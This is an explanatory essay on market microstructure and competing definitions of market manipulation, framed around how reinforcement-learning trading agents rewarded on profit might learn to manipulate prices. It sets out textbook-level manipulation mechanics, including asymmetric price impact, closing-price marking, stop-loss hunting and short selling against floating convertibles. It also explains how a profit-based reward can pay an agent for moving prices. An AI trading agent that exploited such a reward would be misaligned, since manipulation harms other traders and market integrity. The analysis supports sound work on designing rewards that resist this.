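# Separating manipulative from legitimate profit in the training of trading agents

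## How do traders make money, and how do their orders move prices?

Market manipulation is, roughly, trading that profits by pushing a price around or by misleading the people who read it. Congress banned it from American stock markets in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) wrote that federal courts still disagreed about whether trading alone, with no false statement attached, can ever count as manipulation. Some economists would decide by asking whether a trader's profit came from knowing something, supplying a service to other traders, or moving the price. Others ask about intent and harm to the market. The choice of test matters to anyone who builds a trading agent, a program that learns to buy and sell by trial and error, because the builder has to decide what the program should learn to maximise, which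 is usually profit.

### The order book

Almost all stock exchanges now run on an electronic order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. A trader who posts a limit order chooses whether to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, and the order rests in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best resting orders on the other side. The highest resting price to buy is the best bid, and the lowest resting price to sell is the best ask. The gap between them is the spread, and the point halfway between them is the mid price.

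Suppose the best bid is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.10. A trader who immediately buys a share at $10.10 and then sells it at $10.00 loses ten cents, which goes to whoever owned the two resting orders. Liquidity profit is the spread a trader earns in this way, when others trade against its resting orders. Firms that specialize in earning it are called market makers, and today they are typically high-frequency traders who constantly revise their quotes. Liquidity means how cheaply and quickly others can trade without moving the price.

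Large orders move the price. If only 500 shares are offered at $10.10, an order to buy 2,000 buys those and then the shares offered at $10.11, $10.12 and higher. Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. Part of it is mechanical, as in this example, and the rest comes from what other people infer when they see someone buying. Understanding that inference requires knowing who might be on the other side of a trade.

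### Why a market maker needs a spread

An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given all the facts, including those the market doesn't know. Informed traders have a more accurate estimate of this value than the current price. They may have analysed public documents well, reacted first to an announcement, or learned something inside the company. Uninformed traders have no such advantage and trade for other reasons, such as to save, raise cash, rebalance a portfolio, or have fun.

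An informed trader buys only when the asset is worth more than the ask and sells only when it is worth less than the bid, so a market maker loses on average when it trades with one. The market maker cannot refuse these customers because the market is largely anonymous, but it can charge everyone a spread and recover from uninformed traders what it loses to informed ones.

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how large that spread has to be. In their example, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or $11. Suppose the two are equally likely, so anyone without private information values the share at $6, and that one customer in five knows the true value while the other four buy or sell at random. Their formula then gives an ask of $7 and a bid of $5. Out of ten customers, on average, one is an informed buyer, and the market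 maker loses $4 by selling that buyer an $11 share for $7. Four are uninformed buyers, who each pay $1 more than the share is worth on average, so the market maker breaks even. The same calculation applies to sellers at $5.

The $7 ask is also the market maker's expected value for the share after somebody buys it. Before anyone arrives, the market maker thinks the share has a one-half probability of being worth $11. The next buyer might be informed, so a purchase raises that probability to 0.6 by Bayes' rule, which makes the expected value exactly $7. Both quotes then rise, to a bid of $6 and an ask of about $7.92. The purchase raises the price without any published news because it is evidence that the share is worth $11.

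The spread grows with the proportion of informed traders. If there are too many of them, and the uninformed are unwilling to pay a wide spread, no pair of quotes breaks even and trading stops. Market makers also charge a spread because they have running costs and dislike the risk of holding stock. The part of the spread that covers costs makes prices bounce between bid and ask, whereas the part that reflects information moves them lastingly.

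### Kyle's model

Glosten and Milgrom's customers trade one share at a time. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, let traders choose how much to trade, and his simplest version has a single round. An asset's value $v$ is normally distributed with mean $p_0$ and variance $\Sigma_0$. One insider knows $v$ and chooses a quantity $x$ to buy (or to sell, if $x$ is negative). Noise traders, who in this model trade at random, together buy a quantity $u$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_u^2$. Market makers see only the total $x+u$, called the order flow, and cannot tell whose orders are in it. Competition drives their expected profit to zero, so they set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

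The resulting price rule is a straight line:

$$p = p_0 + \lambda(x+u)$$

The number $\lambda$ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. The insider takes it into account. Buying $x$ shares raises the expected price to $p_0+\lambda x$, so the insider expects to earn $(v-p_0-\lambda x)x$, and this is largest at $x=(v-p_0)/2\lambda$. The market makers, for their part, pick the $\lambda$ that makes the line the best possible guess of $v$, given that the insider trades this way. Only one value satisfies both sides:

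$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\sqrt{\Sigma_0}}{\sigma_u}$$

If an asset's value has a prior mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10, and noise trading has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, then $\lambda$ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows the asset is worth $110 does best to buy 1,000 shares, which raises the expected price to $105 and gives an expected profit of $5,000. The same shares would have earned $10,000 at an unchanged price of $100, so price impact halves the profit. The insider deliberately limits the order because of this impact, much as a monopolist limits output.

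Kyle called $1/\lambda$, the order flow needed to move the price by one dollar, the depth of the market. Depth rises with the amount of noise trading and falls with the amount of private information. After the single round of trading, the price reflects half of the insider's information, meaning the remaining variance of $v$ is half what it was. When Kyle extended the model to many rounds, the insider spread the orders out and the price reflected all of the information by the end. So informed trading improves price accuracy, which is how close the market price is to the fundamental value, but it reduces liquidity because market makers must protect themselves against informed traders.

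The insider's profit comes from the noise traders, who push the price up when they buy and down when they sell. In the example they lose $5,000 on average, exactly what the insider gains on average. *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) uses this equality to estimate how much money informed trading makes. From how price changes and order flow moved together in American stocks from 2003 to 2024, it estimates the gains from information at 0.04% of the stocks' total market value a year. Investors paid active fund managers about 0.50% a year in fees over the same period, and Kadan and Manela call this wide gap a puzzle. Their estimate assumes that market makers break even and that informed traders spread their orders out smoothly. If it is roughly right, there is little money to be made from information, and a program that searches for profit may well end up seeking it in other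 ways.

### What a manipulator exploits

In Kyle's equation, $\lambda$ multiplies the whole order flow, so an uninformed trader who buys 1,000 shares raises the expected price by $5, just as the insider does. Market makers are right to read purchases as good news, given who they think is trading, and they would lose money if they stopped. A manipulator exploits this inference by buying without having any good news.

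This is harder to profit from than it sounds. In the example of the share worth $1 or $11, a manipulator who buys one share pays $7, and the bid then rises to only $6. Selling at that bid loses $1 and returns the price to where it began. Buying more shares before selling makes the loss bigger. If sales lower prices as much as purchases raise them, a manipulator who buys and then sells loses the spread.

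So a manipulator needs either a position elsewhere that gains when the price moves, such as a contract that settles on the closing price, or a market where buying and selling move the price by different amounts. Fox and colleagues illustrate the second with an invented trader, Mani, who has no information about a company whose shares stand at $10.00 bid and $10.10 ask. Mani buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days, and each day's buying pushes both quotes up by ten cents, so the bid ends at $11.00. Then he sells 1,000 a day for ten days, and each day's selling pushes the quotes down by only five cents. He buys at an average of $10.55 and sells at an average of $10.75, making $2,000 on 10,000 shares. The market makers who traded with him lose $2,000, and the price ends fifty cents above where it would have been without him.

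Fox and colleagues think that traders can foresee such lopsided responses only occasionally. This could happen, for example, when few shares are offered for sale in the order book, so that purchases raise the price a lot, and many other buyers are about to arrive and absorb the manipulator's sales. Fox and colleagues cite work by the economist Adam Clark-Joseph on stock-index futures, in which eight high-frequency traders regularly lost money on small orders and sometimes made a lot on large ones. Clark-Joseph interprets the small orders as tests of how thin the book is. This evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the traders' reasons, but a program could discover the same pattern by experiment.

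### A learning agent and its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025), a review of the field, uses the definition by the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which an agent learns to make decisions by taking actions in an environment so as to maximise cumulative reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number. The training algorithm then makes actions that led to more reward more likely, without anyone telling the agent which trades are good.

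*Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) trained agents of this kind to make markets in contracts that pay one unit if a named event happens and nothing otherwise. The single-agent version observes the five best price levels on each side of the book, the balance of buying and selling interest, recent price moves, its own inventory and the time left. It then picks one of seventeen combinations of bid and ask quotes, or posts nothing. Agents that trade stocks are often simpler. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026) observes its cash and holdings, closing prices and some technical indicators, and buys or sells up to a fixed number of shares of each stock.

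The reward in that stock-trading system is the change in the value of the portfolio from one step to the next, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025) has the same rule. Lejmi's basic reward comes to the same thing by a longer route. It adds up two amounts:

- the distance between the mid price and the price at which the agent bought or sold, times the quantity;
- the inventory the agent already held, times the change in the mid price since the last step.

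Over a training episode, these step-by-step rewards sum to the change in the agent's account value (cash plus inventory valued at the mid price). The rule is popular because the builder cares about that value, and the agent gets feedback throughout the episode instead of only at the end. Lejmi also lists drawbacks, including that random price movements swamp the signal about whether the agent quoted well.

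The two amounts do not separate profit by source, because the second rewards the agent whenever the price moves in favour of its inventory, whatever moved the price. Under this reward, Mani has collected $5,000 by the end of his ten days of buying, before selling anything, because he holds 10,000 shares at an average cost of $10.55 and the mid price is $11.05. Selling then reduces his total reward by $3,000. If the price had fallen as steeply as it rose, selling would have erased the whole $5,000, but an episode that happened to end on day ten would still have given him the full amount.

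Whether an agent can learn this depends on where it trains. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) assumes the agent is a price-taker, whose actions have no influence on the market, so it cannot profit from moving prices. Lejmi's simulator passes the agent's orders through a real matching engine together with recorded orders from other traders. The agent can use up resting orders there, but the recorded traders cannot react to it, and Mani's profit depends on such reactions. In a live market, or in a simulator whose other traders respond, an agent has the opportunity to profit this way.

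A trading account does not show where its profit came from. A $2,000 gain could come from foreseeing an earnings report, from earning five cents a share for providing immediacy on 40,000 shares, or from doing what Mani did. An agent trained on profit receives the same reward in each case, and training makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. The question is whether anyone can separate the profit by source while the agent is still learning.

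## How does Kyle and Viswanathan's definition of illegal manipulation work?

American law bans manipulation without defining it exactly, and Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, complained that economists use the word imprecisely too. They proposed classifying a trading strategy as illegal price manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that makes both prices less accurate and markets less liquid.

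The word "unless" makes this a necessary condition. A strategy that lacks the intent, the harm to accuracy or the harm to liquidity is not manipulation, but a strategy with all three isn't automatically illegal. In the slides for a talk of the same title, Kyle and Viswanathan (2009) went a little further by defining strategies that undermine both accuracy and liquidity as illegal.

The test depends on what the trader intended and how the trading affected everyone else, not on how much the trader earned or where the money came from. A scheme can meet the definition even if it loses money, and trading can fall outside it even if all the profit comes from moving the price. Definitions that sort profit by its source can therefore classify the same trades differently.

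### Why both harms are necessary

According to Kyle and Viswanathan, financial markets are useful in two ways. Accurate prices help investors and companies see where resources are worth using, and liquid markets let people transfer risk cheaply. Ordinary trading often improves one of these while making the other worse. In the example from Kyle's model, the insider's trading reduces the market's uncertainty about the asset (its standard deviation) from $10 to about $7, but it also causes each share bought to raise the price by half a cent. Without the insider, orders would carry no information, so market makers would have no reason to move the price.

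Hedgers, who trade to reduce a risk they already carry, have roughly the opposite effect. Their orders can push the price away from the fundamental value, but they make trading cheaper for everyone because a smaller share of market makers' customers are informed.

If harm to liquidity were enough, all informed trading would be suspect, including a researcher's. If harm to accuracy were enough, a farmer who sold wheat futures to lock in a price could be a manipulator. Requiring both harms protects the researcher and the farmer, and spares a regulator from deciding how much accuracy is worth how much liquidity. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, explain that a trader who damages one and improves the other may do more good than harm, depending on the social value of each. When both get worse, a regulator doesn't need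 to know those values. Kyle and Viswanathan call such schemes "unambiguously bad".

Their favourite example is the squeeze, in which a trader gains control of so much of a commodity that people who have promised to deliver it must buy from that trader at a high price. They cite the Hunt brothers' squeeze of the silver market in 1979–80. During a squeeze, the price may be a good forecast of next month's price, because traders correctly estimate the chance that the squeeze will continue. Economists would call that market efficient, since nobody can use available information to predict returns. But the price is still inaccurate in the sense that matters here, because it makes silver look scarcer to factories and mines than it really is. The risk of being squeezed also makes people warier of trading, which reduces liquidity.

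### Running four strategies through the test

The definition excludes an informed trader's purchase of an underpriced share because it makes the price more accurate, even though it makes the market less liquid. Kyle and Viswanathan also exclude bluffing, where a trader with good news mixes in some sales to disguise the buying. They argue that bluffing may slightly increase liquidity for others, and that the extra profit encourages people to do research. They approve of speculation on private information only if the trader acquired it legitimately.

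Market making is easier to classify as legitimate because it increases liquidity. If manipulation meant trading against your own information, a market maker who expected the price to rise but still sold to a customer would be a manipulator. Kyle and Viswanathan reject that definition partly for this reason. They also reject deceit as the defining feature, since the oil cartel OPEC restricts supply openly.

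A pump-and-dump scheme harms both price accuracy and liquidity. Suppose a manipulator buys 10,000 shares at $10, announces a contract that doesn't exist, and sells at $15 to people who believed the announcement. The price is $5 too high until the truth comes out. Liquidity suffers because investors learn that they can't rely on company announcements. Fox and colleagues add that a manipulator who trades on a false statement is a kind of informed trader, because he knows the price is wrong. Market makers have to widen the spread to cover what they lose to such traders.

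Trading to move a settlement price is the difficult case. Some contracts settle in cash according to a published price, such as the last price of the day. Suppose a trader holds such contracts on 100 barrels of oil, which costs $50 a barrel. She buys ten barrels just before the close, which pushes the price to $53, so her contracts pay $300 more. When the price falls back to $50, she loses at most $30 on the barrels. Her contracts are an external interest, a position elsewhere that gains when the price moves.

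Her purchase makes the closing price less accurate, so whether it meets the definition depends on its effect on liquidity. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tested the effects of such trading in a laboratory, with 96 students trading in groups of twelve. A share was worth 20, 40 or 80 units of experimental money, and each student knew one value that it didn't have, so together they had enough information to work out the real value. In half of the trading periods in the main treatment, one randomly chosen student instead earned 15 units for every unit by which the last price exceeded the period's median price. These manipulators reduced both accuracy and liquidity. Liquidity was lower even when no manipulator was present, because the other students knew that there might be one. On this evidence, such trading meets the definition, provided the trader has the required intent.

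Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, reached the opposite conclusion about liquidity. They studied contracts on the exchange Polymarket that pay $1 if Bitcoin rises over a five-minute window and nothing otherwise. After these contracts launched in February 2026, net order flow in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. When the contract was close to even odds, about a quarter of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by genuine news would have lasted. Yet the market for Bitcoin itself became deeper around these closes, with more resting orders to trade against.

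Kyle's formula shows why this can happen. A manipulator's trades to push the price contain no information, so they work like extra noise trading if market makers can't predict them. Raising the standard deviation of noise trading from 1,000 to 2,000 shares halves the price impact $\lambda$, from half a cent to a quarter of a cent. In Kyle's model, the insider then trades twice as much and the price is as accurate as before, but in Dai and colleagues' model the settlement price becomes less accurate. Liquidity improves in both models, so the strategy falls outside the definition if one looks only at the market for the underlying asset.

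The laboratory and Polymarket results may differ because of who supplied the liquidity. Dai and colleagues model a market maker who faces a smaller proportion of informed customers when manipulators are present. The students in the laboratory had no market maker and had to protect themselves from each other. This explanation is uncertain, but it suggests that the same trade could be manipulation in one market and not in another.

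### Which profits does the definition allow?

Kyle and Viswanathan's slides treat speculation as benign when the trader tries to profit from legitimate private information or from bearing risk for others. But several other strategies on their benign list earn money from price impact, so the list isn't limited to forecast profit and liquidity profit.

Kyle and Viswanathan distinguish manipulation from the routine use of market power. The insider in Kyle's (1985) model buys fewer shares than a price-taker would because his buying affects the price, and nobody calls that manipulation. They also discuss market depth arbitrage, which means trading when the market is thin and reversing the trade when it is deep. Under the same heading they put "fishing for stops", which usually means pushing the price to a level that triggers other people's automatic orders. Kyle (1985) had shown that a predictable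 difference in depth would offer unlimited profits, so it can't survive in his model's equilibrium. Kyle and Viswanathan argue that, under looser assumptions, trading on such differences may smooth liquidity over time and improve depth for some traders.

That description comes close to fitting Mani, the invented manipulator whose purchases moved the price by ten cents a day and whose sales moved it by five. All of his $2,000 was own-impact profit. Fox and colleagues think trading like his harms both liquidity and price accuracy. Market makers lose money to Mani, and lose again if better-informed traders later push the price back down from $10.50 to $10.00, so they widen the spread for everyone. The wider spread makes research less profitable, so fewer people do it and prices become less accurate in the long run as well. If Fox and colleagues are right, Mani's strategy meets the two-harm definition,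 but it doesn't if he mostly evens out differences in depth. A complete breakdown of his profit wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about his effect on other traders.

### Is the definition too narrow?

Fox and colleagues object that a scheme can improve one property but damage the other more. Suppose a strategy makes prices more accurate, which is worth $1 million to society, but reduces liquidity, which costs society $10 million. Society is $9 million worse off, yet the strategy isn't manipulation under the two-harm test.

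The Polymarket case goes the other way, with lower accuracy and higher liquidity. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, which made $8.2 million in the affected windows over two months, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. A similar group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before Polymarket began settling on a 60-second average instead of a single price, and $8,000 in the 79 days after. It would be strange for a definition of manipulation to leave this scheme out, but the $8.2 million is mostly a transfer between traders, and Kyle and Viswanathan's test is about efficiency. To show that the scheme did net harm in their sense, someone would have to value the lost accuracy and compare it with the gain in liquidity.

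Kyle and Viswanathan don't seem to have published a reply, but a defender of their test could reasonably answer that a rule against net harm would also cover trading that almost nobody considers manipulative. For example, a firm that reads earnings announcements a millisecond faster than anyone else makes prices accurate a millisecond sooner, which is worth very little. It also costs market makers money, which they recover through wider spreads. The firm may well do net harm, but it hasn't manipulated the market. Under such a rule, courts would have to estimate the social value of accuracy and liquidity in every case, and traders couldn't know in advance how the estimate would come out.

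The defender can add that the definition only determines what counts as manipulation, and that other conduct can still be banned. Kyle and Viswanathan list conduct that should be illegal even though it isn't manipulation. One example is front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its own customer's order. Another is quoting fake prices to influence cash-settled contracts, if this doesn't affect future trading opportunities. A legislature could ban the Polymarket trades on similar grounds.

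In that case the defender might also argue that the trading does meet the definition if the prediction market counts as well as the Bitcoin market. In Dai and colleagues' model, ordinary buyers of the contract get worse than fair odds, which is a cost of trading even though the contract's spread is zero. This seems a fair reading, since the test is worded for markets in general, but it leaves open how to combine a gain in one market with a loss in another.

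The reply works well against a simple rule about net harm, but less well against Fox and colleagues, who don't propose one. They would also ask whether one can distinguish the strategy from acceptable trading, whether it fits the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", whether it is profitable often enough to matter, and whether a ban would do more good than harm. The fast reader of earnings announcements probably isn't a manipulator in the ordinary sense. So the two-harm test is clearer, but Fox and colleagues' approach covers more conduct. In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, Fletcher (2018) similarly proposed that open-market trades count as manipulative only if they both impede a market's efficiency and undermine its integrity.

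### Identical trades, different intent

Even if everyone agreed about the harms, a regulator would still need to know what the trader intended, which Kyle and Viswanathan admit is difficult. They warn that a legal and an illegal scheme might involve identical behaviour, "differing only perhaps in private information in the mind of the perpetrator" (quoted in Ledgerwood and Carpenter, *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*).

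Their slides give an example from work by the economists Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel. A trader sells borrowed shares in a good company that needs to raise money. The price falls so far that investors, who take the price as a sign of the company's prospects, refuse to fund it. The company fails and the trader profits. Another trader who sincerely believed the company was bad might make the same sales, and would then be protecting buyers from paying too much. Similarly, an over-optimistic chief executive and a dishonest one can make the same cheerful, unfalsifiable statements.

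Some legal scholars, notably Daniel Fischel and David Ross, have concluded from problems like these that the law should abandon the concept of manipulation. Kyle and Viswanathan disagree, because some schemes leave evidence. For instance, they think investigators can diagnose a squeeze from the unusual way the squeezer finances its holdings. Ledgerwood and Carpenter look for repeated, unusual losses on trades that move a price, combined with a larger position that benefits from the price change. They concede that a trader can nearly always offer an innocent explanation for a loss, such as needing to sell quickly.

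Fox and colleagues would rely partly on timing. They think it would be a remarkable coincidence if a trader with an external interest had an innocent reason to buy just before the moment that determines the interest's value. But Kyle and Viswanathan describe an innocent trader who does this. A refinery might need 100 barrels of oil and hold cash-settled contracts on 100 barrels to fix its cost at $50 a barrel. The contracts expire at the close, so it buys 100 barrels at the closing price to replace them. If this pushes the price to $53 a barrel, the refinery collects $300 more on its contracts and pays $300 more for its oil. It gains nothing from the higher price, whereas the trader who bought ten barrels against contracts on 100 gained at least $270. An investigator could distinguish them by comparing the sizes of the purchase and the contract position, but only if both are visible.

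## Which definitions ask where the profit came from?

Kyle and Viswanathan admit that a legal scheme and an illegal one can consist of identical trades. Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in a 1991 *Harvard Law Review* article that nothing about a trade itself marks it as manipulative, so a definition can only look at what the trader intended. Under the only definition they thought made sense, a manipulator intends to move the price, doesn't believe it would have moved that way without the trade, and profits solely from the ability to move it, not from valuable information.

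That definition does depend on where the profit came from, but Fischel and Ross stated it to argue that the law shouldn't use it. They said that finding out why someone traded is guesswork, and that a ban based on guesswork deters people with good reasons to trade. They also thought a ban was unnecessary because nobody could expect to profit from moving prices by trading alone, and anyone who tried would lose money and stop.

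They gave two arguments for this last claim, both of which Fox and colleagues try to answer. The first is that a large company's shares have many close substitutes, so holders will readily sell to a determined buyer and switch to something similar, and the price will barely move. The second is that if other traders assume a buyer has good news, they will assume the same person has bad news when the selling starts. The price then falls back, and the would-be manipulator loses the spread.

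Fox and colleagues reject the argument about substitutes because market makers can't tell who is trading, so any order moves the price at least a little. The argument that the price falls back when the trader sells is better, but it assumes selling moves the price as much as buying does.

### When buying and reselling can pay

A little algebra shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose each share bought raises both quotes by $a$, each share sold lowers them by $b$, and the spread is $s$. A trader with no information buys $N$ shares in small pieces and then sells them all. On average, the purchases happen $aN/2$ above the original ask. By the time the selling starts, the bid has risen by $aN$, and the sales happen on average $bN/2$ below that peak. The profit is

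$$\frac{(a-b)N^2}{2} - sN$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the trader loses the spread on every share, as Fischel and Ross predicted. In the example of Mani, a hypothetical manipulator, $a$ is a hundredth of a cent and $b$ is half that. He gains $2,500 on 10,000 shares and pays $1,000 in spread, for a profit of $1,500. (Fox and colleagues get $2,000 because they have him buy each day's shares at that day's opening ask.) The gain before the spread grows with the square of the number of shares, while the cost of the spread grows in proportion to it, so a round trip in this market makes money only above 4,000 shares.

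Researchers who build mathematical models of price impact have turned this into a definition. *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool* (2012) uses Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl's definition, under which price manipulation is trading that ends with the position it started with and earns a positive expected profit by exploiting its own price impact. A trader could repeat such a round trip at ever larger scale and expect unlimited revenue, so modellers consider a model that allows it defective. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) requires that in any viable model, nobody without information about future prices can profit from a round trip.

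This is the purest definition by source of profit. It doesn't mention intent, deception or harm, and it applies equally to a trader who finds the strategy by accident and one who plans it. But modellers use the word "manipulation" for a property of their equations, and they don't claim that everything with that property should be illegal.

Real markets may not satisfy the modellers' condition. Fox and colleagues describe three situations in which a trader might predict that orders in one direction will move the price more than orders in the other.

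The simplest case is the period before an earnings announcement. Market makers worry that company insiders are trading, so they adjust their quotes sharply when buyers outnumber sellers. They worry less after the announcement. A manipulator could buy before it and sell after it, but this is risky. If insiders are trading, there is an even chance that they are selling while the manipulator buys. The manipulator then has to buy many shares to move the price at all, and still holds them when the bad news comes out.

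Stop-loss orders create another opportunity for manipulation. A trader who has sold borrowed shares loses money if the price rises, and may limit the loss with an order to buy automatically if the price reaches a set level. If many such orders sit just above the current price, a manipulator's purchases trigger them, and they push the price up further. The manipulator's later sales don't trigger comparable automatic selling, because most automatic sell orders are well below the price by then. But exchanges and brokers keep these orders hidden, so the manipulator has to trade to find out whether they are there.

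The remaining situation is the thin order book, which the eight high-frequency traders in futures may have exploited with their small test orders. According to Clark-Joseph, they sent the tests only after forecasting a wave of buying that could absorb their later sales.

Fox and colleagues conclude that opportunities for profitable manipulation exist but are fairly rare. That seems enough to refute the claim that manipulation can't be profitable, but it doesn't address Fischel and Ross's other objection, that nobody can tell a manipulator from an ordinary trader.

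### Ruling out the other reasons to trade

Fox and colleagues approach that objection by elimination. They begin with every motive for trading other than profiting solely from the price impact of the trades, leaving aside trades that accompany a false statement. They offer these examples:

- having information that the price doesn't reflect;
- providing liquidity;
- buying shares without special information to earn the ordinary return for their risk;
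- selling shares to pay for consumption;
- moving to a more suitable balance of risk and return;
- responding when the price reaches a level fixed in advance by analysis of public information;
- watching quotes and trades for signs that others are informed, and trading in the same direction.

When a person expects to profit from trades that have none of these motives, Fox and colleagues infer that the expected profit must come from the price movement alone. This is a residual test, because it treats profit as manipulative when the other explanations fail. They credit the economist Lawrence Harris with a similar approach, and note that Fischel and Ross recognised a similar concept but didn't think anyone could apply it.

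Passing the test means only that the trading isn't this kind of manipulation. Some informed trading passes but is illegal insider trading, which other parts of securities law deal with.

The test also concerns expected profit, not realized profit. Fox and colleagues imagine a person who buys and sells for ordinary reasons at a time when the price response is asymmetric. She unknowingly profits from her own price impact, and they wouldn't call her a manipulator, although her trades look just like Mani's. The modellers' definition doesn't distinguish her from Mani if those trades had a positive expected profit for anyone who made them.

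An argument by elimination can go wrong if its list of alternatives is incomplete. Fox and colleagues say that theirs isn't exhaustive, so a trader with a strange but harmless reason could fail the test because nobody thought of it. They accept that the practical question is what evidence would show that part of someone's trading was meant only to move the price. Their answer depends on which of three types of manipulation is at issue.

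Mani's strategy is what they call naked open market manipulation. The trader has no other position that benefits, so the profit depends on an asymmetric price response. They would punish the strategy only with proof that the trader had good reason to expect the asymmetry. When the trading precedes an earnings announcement, nothing observable separates a manipulator from an analyst who bought because of careful research and sold when it proved right, so they would require direct evidence, such as an email. A manipulator who exploits stop-loss orders or a thin book has to test the market first, and they would punish a profitable series of purchases and sales that followed such testing.

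Open market manipulation with an external interest doesn't need an asymmetric response, because the trades can lose money as long as the trader's other position gains more. Fox and colleagues think it does little to liquidity and distorts prices only briefly. Their main objection is that it makes contracts more expensive, because people whose contracts refer to a market price would have to watch each other's trading or use a full-day average, which is harder to move. Since Fox and colleagues count this cost, they can condemn trading that might pass the two-harm test.

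A test based on price impact doesn't catch misstatement manipulation, where someone spreads a lie about a company and trades on it. In the earlier pump-and-dump example, the manipulator's $50,000 profit came from the false announcement, and his sales, if anything, pushed the price back towards the fundamental value. A test that compares the actual price with the price without his orders would count the whole gain as forecast profit, because a false announcement isn't an order. Fox and colleagues avoid this result by judging the lie and the trades together, and compare the manipulator to an arsonist who puts out his own fire. A definition that looks only at orders would need a separate ban on lying.

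### The bondholder who sold short

Their evidence for naked manipulation includes an unusual kind of bond, the floating-price convertible. An ordinary convertible bond lets its holder exchange it for a fixed number of shares. The number for a floating-price convertible depends on the share price at the time, so the holder always receives shares worth the bond's face value. A $250,000 bond converts into 25,000 shares at a price of $10 and 50,000 shares at $5.

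Suppose the share price is $10, and the holder sells 50,000 borrowed shares, which drives the price down to $5. The average sale price is $7.50, so the holder collects $375,000. The holder then converts the $250,000 bond at $5 and repays the loan with the 50,000 shares received from the company. The holder has made a profit of $125,000, or 50%, without any information about the company.

Fox and colleagues count this as naked manipulation, even though the bond looks like an external interest. The holder's sales moved the price a lot, but closing the position did not move it, because the shares came from the company. They call this the ultimate asymmetric price reaction. In the formula above, with selling and buying swapped, $b$ would be zero.

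One could equally classify the bond as an external interest. If $10 was the right price, the holder lost $125,000 by selling shares worth $500,000 for $375,000, but gained $250,000 because the bond delivered shares worth $500,000 instead of $250,000. The net profit is $125,000 either way, so the label depends on whether one treats the conversion as the return half of a trade or as a separate position. The designer of an algorithm that handles the two types differently would have to choose in advance.

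Pierre Hillion and Theo Vermaelen studied 467 of these bonds, issued by 261 companies between 1994 and 1998. The companies' share prices fell by 34% on average over the following year, and 85% of the returns were negative. Hillion and Vermaelen blame aggressive short selling by bondholders. The evidence is suggestive, but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the short selling may have had other explanations, and companies desperate enough to issue such bonds may have been in decline anyway.

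### Losing money on purpose

Ledgerwood and Carpenter start from unexplained losses instead of unexplained profits. They define loss-based manipulation as intentionally losing money on anomalous trades that help set a price, in order to benefit positions whose value depends on that price. They call the loss-making trades the trigger, the price the nexus, and the positions that gain the target.

For the trader who bought ten barrels of oil before the close, the trigger is her purchase, the nexus is the closing price, and the target is her contracts on 100 barrels. Ledgerwood and Carpenter treat her choice as an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, so the target has to be large relative to the trigger.

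A willingness to lose money also explains how a small trader can move a price. Buyers normally offer no more than an asset is worth to them, so other people treat a purchase as evidence of the asset's value. A trader willing to overpay faces less competition the more she overpays, so she can almost always complete the trade. Her willingness to accept losses gives her influence that economists usually assume requires a large market share.

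Ledgerwood and Carpenter measure the loss against the trader's opportunity cost, which is what she could have earned by trading differently. Suppose a company has agreed to buy 1,000 barrels of oil at a published index, an average of reported trades. It also owns 100 barrels that it bought for $45 each. Other buyers would pay $50, but the company sells at $47, which lowers the index by $1. Its accounts show a $200 profit on the sale. It lost $300 compared with selling at $50, but saved $1,000 on the oil it had agreed to buy. A test based only on accounting losses would not detect the $300 loss.

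Opportunity cost is harder to prove than an accounting loss, however, because an accuser has to show that the trader knew about the better price and deliberately turned it down. Ledgerwood and Carpenter therefore also require that the trades be anomalous, though they admit that this might look like replacing one vague standard with another. The target can also be hard to find if the trader holds it somewhere an investigator can't see.

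The loss-based definition doesn't cover every kind of manipulation, and isn't meant to. *Triggers and Targets* (2017), published by Brattle, the consulting firm where Ledgerwood and Carpenter worked, describes how the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, left the definition out of a rule. An official, David Meister, explained that it was narrower than the authority Congress had given the agency. Brattle agrees that this is true of the loss-based definition taken alone. A false statement can move a price at no cost to the person who makes it, and a trader with market power can profit from the price movement directly. Ledgerwood and Carpenter's wider framework accepts both as triggers, but it then drops the requirement that made it distinctive, that the trigger lose money.

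In Dai and colleagues' model of such a scheme, which uses Bitcoin prediction contracts, part of what ordinary buyers lose goes to the prediction market's market maker and part is the manipulator's profit. The rest pays for the trigger, the manipulator's losing trades in Bitcoin. That money goes to the Bitcoin market maker, who takes the other side of those trades and uses it to cover losses to informed traders.

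### Moving a quote without trading

A trader can also move a price without buying or selling anything. In spoofing, the best-known example, a trader posts orders she intends to cancel, to make other people think there is more demand or supply than there is. *Manipulating Citadel* (Fox, Glosten and Guan, 2024) analyses a subtler strategy that needn't fool any person.

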